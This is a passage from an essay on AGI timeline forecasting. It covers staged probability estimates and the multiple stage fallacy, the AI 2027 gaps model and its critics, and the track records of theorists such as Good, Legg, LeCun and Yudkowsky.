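The equal weights are arbitrary, and the total can mislead. An AI with 90 points could still forget everything it learnt at work each day. An AI can also get full marks in a category too early. GPT-5 had 10 out of 10 for mathematics a year before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The list covers only cognitive abilities, so an AI that could not control a robot well enough to empty a dishwasher without breaking the plates could still fully meet this definition of AGI. It would not meet the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, which includes physical work.

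The row of zeros for long-term memory is the most useful part. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe long context windows, which let a model keep a lot of text in view, as a workaround for the lack of long-term memory rather than a replacement for it. LeCun and Patel name much the same gap, and anyone can test for it by teaching a model something and checking whether it still knows it a week later. If a model passes such tests but still can't work as Patel's video editor, then all three lists left out something else the job requires.

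## Turning a list of difficulties into a date or a probability

To get a date from a list of obstacles, forecasters have to decide how long each obstacle will take to clear, whether people can work on several at once, and whether the list is complete. They then either add up the times or multiply the chances of success, and the answer depends heavily on those decisions.

### Five obstacles and three dates

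Suppose that AGI needs five things nobody knows how to build, and that each takes an average of four years to work out. Suppose also that the chance of solving any one of them in the next month stays the same however long people have been trying. The time needed to solve each one then follows an exponential distribution.

If researchers can start on each problem only after solving the one before, the average wait is 5 × 4 = 20 years. If they work on all five at once, they only have to wait for the slowest. With five problems open, the first solution arrives after 4/5 of a year on average. The next takes another 4/4 of a year, and so on until only one problem is left, which takes four more years. The total is

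4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 9.1 years

If all five problems are symptoms of one missing idea, the average wait is only four years.

| How the problems get solved | Average wait for five | With an unlisted sixth | If one proves unnecessary | Chance of solving all five within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 20 years | 24 years | 16 years | 11% |
| All at once, separately | 9.1 years | 9.8 years | 8.3 years | 65% |
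| By a single advance | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | 92% |

An obstacle that nobody listed adds four years if people must solve the problems in order, but only eight months if they can work on them all together. (The bottom row assumes that the single advance also solves the sixth problem. If it doesn't, and people work on both at once, the average wait is six years.)

The person who told Sotala that continual learning would largely follow from better memory was arguing for something like the bottom row. The four-year average is also invented. If each problem took twelve years, every wait in the table would triple. Two people who agree on all five obstacles could therefore disagree about the date, with one expecting AGI in 4 years and the other in 60.

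### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

The best-known attempt to multiply probabilities is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Their definition of transformative AGI is demanding. The AI must do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which excludes expensive superhuman AI and cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities. They named ten steps and estimated the chance of each by 2043, given that all the earlier ones had succeeded.

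| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% |
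| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4%. Few of the individual numbers look extreme. Ten steps at 58% each would give the same result, while ten at 79% would give 10% and ten at 93% would give about even odds.

Three and a half years later, the two software estimates look too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed to machines' slow progress at walking and driving, but AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics and learnt a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. It still can't learn a job the way an employee does, so neither step is complete.

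The 16% for running costs matters most. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, judged that AI agents were already about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task in METR's software tests. Those agents could do only a small part of human work, and an AI that could do all of it might need much more computation. Still, current prices don't suggest that $25 an hour is an especially hard target.

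Robots have further to go. The humanoids that clean homes in San Francisco rent for $30 an hour, but only in a small pilot. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. That would pay for a lot of chips and power, but factories and power stations take years to build. None of the five derailments has happened so far. If their risk is spread evenly over the two decades, the chance of avoiding them all has risen from 38% to about 45%.

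Someone who now gave the first five steps 90%, 80%, 70%, 80% and 80%, and put the chance of avoiding the derailments at 45%, would get roughly 15%. That is more than 30 times the original answer, from the same ten steps. The new numbers are no better founded than the old ones, but they aren't obviously unreasonable.

### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of calculation years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example came from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump, the eventual nominee, a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump had to survive and given him a 50% chance at each. After Trump had survived four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

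Yudkowsky thought people who multiply the probabilities of successive stages tend to make three mistakes. They forget that each success should change their view of the stages that follow. For example, a candidate who has won four times is probably stronger than they first thought. They also overlook other routes to the same result, which make some of the listed stages unnecessary. And because they prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, a long enough list will push their estimate for almost any event towards zero.

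The first mistake can have a large effect. Suppose that five steps each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose that AGI is either an easy problem, in which case each step has a 90% chance, or a hard one, in which case each has a 10% chance, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each step taken alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of all five is

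(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 ≈ 30%

With 70% and 30% in place of 90% and 10%, the probability would be 8.5%. To get the right answer of 30% in the 90% and 10% case by multiplying, a forecaster would have to give the first step 50%, the second 82%, the third 89% and the last two about 90%. Each success makes it more likely that the problem is an easy one, so the later numbers are correct even though they sound overconfident.

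Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked for conditional probabilities, so they didn't assume the steps were independent, but critics can question whether they adjusted the later numbers enough. When they posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter asked what the first 60% referred to. The argument for that figure drew on the many ways complicated projects go wrong, yet later steps added a discount in case the algorithms were too slow to be useful. If the two discounts overlap, multiplying the probabilities counts some failures twice.

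Another exchange concerned whether early AGI would help to build the chips and power stations that later AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that if training the first AGI takes between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ operations, that AGI can't help to build the hardware for its own training. They therefore considered only its predecessors, such as better narrow AI, and expected no explosion in construction from those. This is a good answer if the range is right, but even its lower end is about 150,000 times what Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took. If AGI needs far less, it will probably be cheaper to run and need fewer new factories, so uncertainty about the number of operations affects both the 16% and the 46%.

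Correlation can also lower the product. Rapid progress in software might make governments more likely to halt AI, or make a war over chip factories more likely. Steps six and eight should then get lower probabilities than they would if estimated separately.

### When multiplying is the right thing to do

Yudkowsky's label makes it easy to dismiss a staged estimate without finding anything wrong with it. He also attacked the blogger Jeff Kaufman's staged estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) accepted that Yudkowsky had described a way to get predictions wrong, but some readers couldn't find those mistakes in Kaufman's estimate. One reader did find a plausible correlation between the stages. By Kaufman's numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage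 would go well. If they did, cryonics had probably become big and successful, which would make revival more likely too. Another commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, remembered its best forecasters using staged estimates all the time.

People who don't multiply often make the opposite error. In the 1970s the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found that many people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The run of seven has only a 48% chance. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a related error among professional forecasters. One group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations a higher probability than another group gave a break in relations for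 any reason. A detailed story about how AGI arrives in 2027 could seem likely for the same reason.

Breaking an event into parts also changes the probability people give it. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students put the share of American deaths from natural causes at 58%. Other students, who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, gave figures totaling 73%. Splitting up unnatural causes raised the estimate from 32% to 53%. The true shares were above 90% for natural causes and below 10% for unnatural ones, so the breakdown improved the first estimate and made the second worse.

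A list of ten necessary steps draws attention to ten ways to fail, so it probably makes failure seem more likely than a single question about the outcome would. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out that a list of routes to success has the opposite effect. If someone gives each of five independent routes to AGI a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 67%. If each deserved only 10%, it would be 41%.

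People who read a list of obstacles to AGI may also give too little weight to the ones it leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found this kind of neglect when they showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major branches, people should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" about sixfold, but they only roughly doubled it.

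### Adding up the gaps in *AI 2027*

Forecasters who want a date usually estimate how long each difficulty will take to overcome and add up the times. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in "benchmarks and gaps", one of two models behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It forecasts when there will be a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The model starts from the date when AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems. Lifland and Jurkovic took that score to be roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 rate of progress. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated times for the same gaps.

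| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or precise instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Managing several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
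| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The gaps come strictly in order, because each milestone includes all the previous ones. That puts the model in the top row of the five-obstacle table, although the forecasters shortened some gaps that overlapped with earlier ones.

The sums are only a rough guide because the forecasters gave ranges and a computer simulated the total. For the large codebases, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the gap would take between 0.5 and 18 months. The model turns this into a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of 0.5 × 18, or 3 months. In each run, it draws a date for RE-Bench and a size for every gap, adds them, and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development. It also correlates the gaps, so that they tend to be large or small together. This makes very short and very long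 waits more common without changing the average of the sum, although it would change the average of a product.

The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three used the same list, so much of the difference comes from their estimates of the gaps. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which gives FutureSearch's view, adds that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

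The last gap is meant to account for the unlisted sixth obstacle. Someone quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people have always discovered more gaps after crossing the ones they had listed. The reply was that, although people once thought chess would require AGI, it had generally been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI far from AGI. Nobody can measure this last gap, and estimates of its size range from 3 to 14.7 months.

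### Measurements and guesses

Lifland and Jurkovic had data on RE-Bench scores, how fast time horizons had grown and how quickly AI had become cheaper, but they said they had estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. For work without tests or precise instructions, Lifland guessed how much AI would lose without repeated attempts and feedback. He multiplied that by a guess about how much harder real work is, then reduced the result by a guess about how much of the problem earlier progress would have solved. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges and got 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to him.

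In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long criticism of the model and its code. titotal (2025) found that the simulation used the forecasters' own dates for reaching a RE-Bench score of 1.5, and never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. The fitted curve put that date between early 2026 and early 2027, but Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025. Jurkovic's date was too early, since the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13.

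titotal also objected to the way the model could speed up time horizons. In some runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from 4.5 months. An infinite number of doublings would then take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so AI would pass any threshold in under four years, however poor it was at the start. One reader changed the initial time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and still got a median of 2035. titotal's broader complaint was that people can't check guesses about the gaps facing a technology that doesn't exist yet.

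Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the criticism was partly right and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that it might be better to leave out RE-Bench altogether, but defended using judgement where data are missing, because leaving an important factor out of a model is also a guess about it. RE-Bench scores give this defence some support. When titotal let the data alone set the highest possible score, the curve implied that AI had nearly reached it at about 0.6. Titotal used this result to show how little the data could settle. Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed a ceiling of about 2, and scores nearly doubled within the year.

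Lifland revised the model in May 2025, which moved its median from December 2028 to March 2030. That December, he and his colleagues disclosed a bug in the original code. In one example, AI was supposed to multiply the pace of research by 1.87 at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06. Correcting the bug would have delayed the model's median by about nine months, longer than most of the gaps on Lifland's list.

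The model did change some minds. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of the gaps argument. He added that it probably convinced him only because other events had already shaped his intuitions. By January 2026 his median was December 2030. (This contradicts Voss's report that he had moved it to 2034 that month. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had mistaken its website's default forecast, which used Lifland's estimates, for Kokotajlo's.)

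The group replaced the model in December 2025 and no longer adds up gaps. The new model forecasts the Automated Coder milestone from the time horizon that AI would need to reach it. The required time horizon is also a guess. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut it from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

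In August the group added a simpler method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would be enough. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

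which gives May 2028. Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about four, which would give September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would give spring 2030. The range is still wide, but most of it comes from one quantity that people can measure better. By November the group had moved its forecasts earlier again, after METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

### Known steps at a known rate

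A list of difficulties can give a useful date only if forecasters can measure how much work remains and how fast it is being done. The planners of the Human Genome Project could measure both. When the project began in 1990, they knew that they had to read about three billion letters of DNA, and they could count how many they read each month, so they could have told if the work was fifty years from completion. They expected it to take fifteen years and announced that they had finished in thirteen.

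For AGI, the closest thing to a set of steps fixed in advance is the ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and his co-authors. A straight line through GPT-4's 27 points in March 2023 and GPT-5's 57 in August 2025 reaches 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten abilities, including the storage of long-term memories, did not improve between the two models. If each ability is extrapolated separately, those three never reach the maximum score, so the same data also imply that AGI never arrives.

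## Theorists' intuitions about how far away AGI is

Some theorists estimate when AGI will arrive without listing the unsolved difficulties. After years of work on a theory of how intelligence or learning works, they have a sense of how much nobody understands yet, and they turn that sense into a number of years. People who answer surveys, by contrast, may give a year without having any theory. Readers can check a list of difficulties one item at a time, but a theorist's estimate is a single judgement, and often only the theorist knows what would change it.

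### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition. Kahneman had built his career on showing where it fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. By the time they published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they mostly agreed.

In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who asked about particular cases found that the nurses were responding to real signs, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature. People need reliable cues and long practice with quick, clear feedback to acquire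 this kind of skill. Confidence is not a reliable sign of it, because a baseless intuition can feel just like a skilled one.

Long-term political forecasting seems to lack reliable cues. The experts whose predictions Philip Tetlock collected did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that competence depends on both the task and the expert. He found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and mathematicians, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

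Here is how some of the features Shanteau identified apply to AI.

| Tasks where experts do well | Predicting next year's models | Predicting the date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The task repeats | Several major releases a year | It happens once |
| Feedback is available | Within months | None until AGI arrives |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | Mostly, where they use the same tests | No, because definitions differ |
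| Objective analysis is possible | Trends in scores and computing power | The same trends, but no agreed finishing line |

Researchers can therefore develop some intuition for next year's models, but it will be rough because they get very little practice compared with chess masters. Someone who has guessed the results of every major release since 2019 has had perhaps a few dozen chances to learn, while a chess master learns 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

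People can easily mistake this skill for an ability to date AGI. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is normal in most professions. They warn that professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements may become overconfident about long-term ones. An AI researcher who was right about the last three models will probably feel qualified to make predictions about 2040.

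### Good's century and Legg's 2028

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. Good (1965) thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines this as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.

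He had a theory behind this. He believed that the brain stores memories and meanings in overlapping groups of neurons, and that an ultraintelligent machine would need something similar, probably a very large artificial neural network. He suggested that tiny radio transmitters might connect its parts. He was right about the neural network, at least for the most capable AI so far, but the century ended without such a machine. His theory concerned how a brain might represent meaning, and it gave him no way to work out how many years engineers would need. (One miss doesn't discredit him, since "more probable than not" allows for almost even odds of failure.)

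Shane Legg's forecast has held up better. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reports that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028 and gave a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He started from a prediction that computers performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would be common by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard benchmark, Frontier, did so in 2022.

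At the end of 2011 Legg left his date unchanged and added a prediction that people could check sooner. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt rather than programmed. No single system had all of these by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, came out in 2022. Legg was too early about both the computers and the proto-AGI, although his date for AGI may still be right.

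Shane Legg's forecast year has stayed the same, but the event he is forecasting may have become easier to achieve. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that his even odds for 2028 apply to an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later, between about 2031 and 2034. His 2009 and 2011 forecasts were for human-level AI, without this division.

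Legg hasn't lowered the standard for AGI as far as he could have. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) ("DeepMind co-founder warns that AI's abilities must not outrun safety") reports that in September he stood by his 2028 forecast and rejected Greg Brockman's announcement of an AGI era. He doubted that GPT-6 Astra met even OpenAI's definition of AGI. If he had agreed with Brockman, he could have claimed that his forecast had come true early.

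It is hard to know whether Legg would have given a later date in 2009 if AGI had been fifty years away, because he relied on trends in computing power, which would probably have looked the same either way.

### LeCun's compounding errors

Besides listing what AI lacks, Yann LeCun has a theoretical argument that language models cannot be the way to AGI. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that the model can't get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

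P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 steps, it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 0.005%. LeCun concluded that such models were doomed without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten, because it knows how to do them, and errs on 1% of steps in the tenth. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but it completes 90% of its 10,000-step tasks without a mistake.

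The formula also assumes that errors can't be corrected. If the model or another program checks each step and redoes the ones that fail, only the errors the check misses matter. This table again uses an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 steps.

| Share of errors caught and fixed | Errors left, on average | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.005% |
| 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |
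| 99.9% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even without any correction, a model would have a 50% chance of finishing 10,000 steps if its error rate fell to 0.007%, about a fourteenth of the original rate. The formula doesn't predict how long that fall would take, so it doesn't give a date.

Long mathematical proofs are a severe test, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The agents surely made many mistakes, but a proof checker rejects invalid steps, so they could try again.

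Mathematicians make mistakes too. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its agents had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which takes about 15,000 pages in the human version. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. People could hardly have completed a proof that long either if every error were fatal.

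LeCun could reply that a system which drafts, checks and retries is no longer just writing one word after another. That is reasonable, but it means his argument doesn't apply to much of what AI companies now build. The argument is stronger for tasks where checking is difficult. For example, an AI that books the wrong hall for a wedding gets no error message, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the guests arrive.

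### Yudkowsky's case against dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a theory of intelligence and strong opinions about AGI, but in his 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" he argued against turning such theories into dates. The essay is a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to match this by around 2010, and strong AI to arrive at about the same time. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

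Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things: the computing power available, C(t); what researchers know about building minds, K(t); and the computing power that AGI requires given that knowledge, R(K). AGI becomes possible once

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec could graph available computing power (C), but nobody could graph knowledge of how to build AGI (K) or knew how much computation AGI would require (R) at any level of knowledge. Estimating the brain's operations more carefully wouldn't have helped, because AI may use computation quite differently from a brain. Yudkowsky compared dating AGI from such estimates to noticing that a brain runs on 20 watts and predicting AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts.

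Yudkowsky mainly criticized Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it might take to train a human-level AI, then asked when companies would be able to afford it. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky remarked that forecasters had been putting AI about thirty years away since the 1980s. He also thought researchers would find methods that needed less computation well before 2050, so her calculation would no longer apply. Defenders of the report answered that it was then still useful as a rough upper limit on the wait.

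Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He found that Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Her large mistake concerned better algorithms, which she expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently people use it) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. To grow by a factor of 10¹², which is roughly the distance her model had to cover, takes

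12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

at the slower rate and about 12 years at the faster one. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

Yudkowsky now looks right that 2052 was too late, but his reasons look weaker. He expected a new approach to replace the existing one, and Alexander thinks no change that large has happened. Yudkowsky also suspected that enlarging the GPT design with the training methods of the time would produce something like GPT-4 and not much better. Companies have since added other kinds of training, so nobody has tested this guess cleanly. Still, someone who took it as a forecast of AI's progress would have been badly surprised by 2026.

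### Views that can't be tested

In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky refused to name a year. He worried that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions, though he admitted that he behaved like someone whose median estimate for AGI was well before 2050.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who then ran the AI company Mechanize, argued that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid predictions that anyone could check before it is too late. This was a criticism of forecasts of catastrophe, but it applies equally to a theorist who says that AGI is closer than people think and won't say how close.

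One answer to this objection is that people can sometimes predict an outcome but not its timing. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in October 2019 could sensibly expect a serious pandemic eventually without knowing that one would begin the next month. He also accepted a version of the objection, since he thought anyone with a model good enough to produce a year like 2050 should be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future.

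The other answer is that he has sometimes made predictions people can check. His prediction about the Mathematical Olympiad was closer than Paul Christiano's. He also gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on the world ending by 2030, though Alexander notes that he wasn't entirely serious.

These answers support Yudkowsky's right to believe, without giving a date, that AGI is coming, but they give other people little reason to adopt his sense that it is near. A few predictions, some good and some bad, are too few to show whether he can distinguish five years from fifty by intuition.

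### What a causal model adds

The best reason to listen to theorists is that some of them know how AGI might work. Any forecaster can look up how often inventions arrive on time, but a theorist may also know which discovery would matter, as Szilard did with neutrons, and so notice it sooner or see why an apparent advance leads nowhere.

Legg reasoned this way. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode recorded in 2023, he traced his date to a Ray Kurzweil book he had read around 2001. It persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could use more of both increasingly valuable. That is roughly what happened, and very few people were saying it in 2001. Todd had a similar success over a shorter period. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement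 learning, giving models longer to think, and building them into agents. So far all four have, although his figures for how quickly AI would improve were too low.

People who agree on how AI will reach AGI can disagree widely about when. Legg and Cotra both expected AI to improve mainly through more computing power and better algorithms, but Legg's median date was 2028 and Cotra's was 2052. Events since then have supported this shared view, which is good evidence against theorists who thought AI would need a quite different foundation. But those events did little by themselves to decide between the two dates, and measurements of how fast algorithms were improving did more.

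Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred explicit models for a related reason. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) they examined five cases, including Dreyfus's criticisms and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident, that their judgement about dates was especially poor, and that models did better than unaided judgement. Another case was Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009, which he based on trends in computing. Volunteers judged about 42% of them true or weakly true, which is respectable for forecasts ten years ahead but well below the 86% Kurzweil had given himself.

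Five cases are too few to show that models are better in general. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with professional judgement. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. But those studies looked at repeated problems, such as predicting students' grades. A good formula needs many similar past cases and conditions that don't change much, and neither is available for predicting AGI.

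An explicit model of AGI therefore has not been proven more accurate than a theorist's guess, but it is easier to correct. Cotra wrote in her report that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, so critics knew which estimate to check. By 2022, years before Crox's recalculation, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had argued that this estimate was too low. Good's 1965 forecast contained no such estimate.
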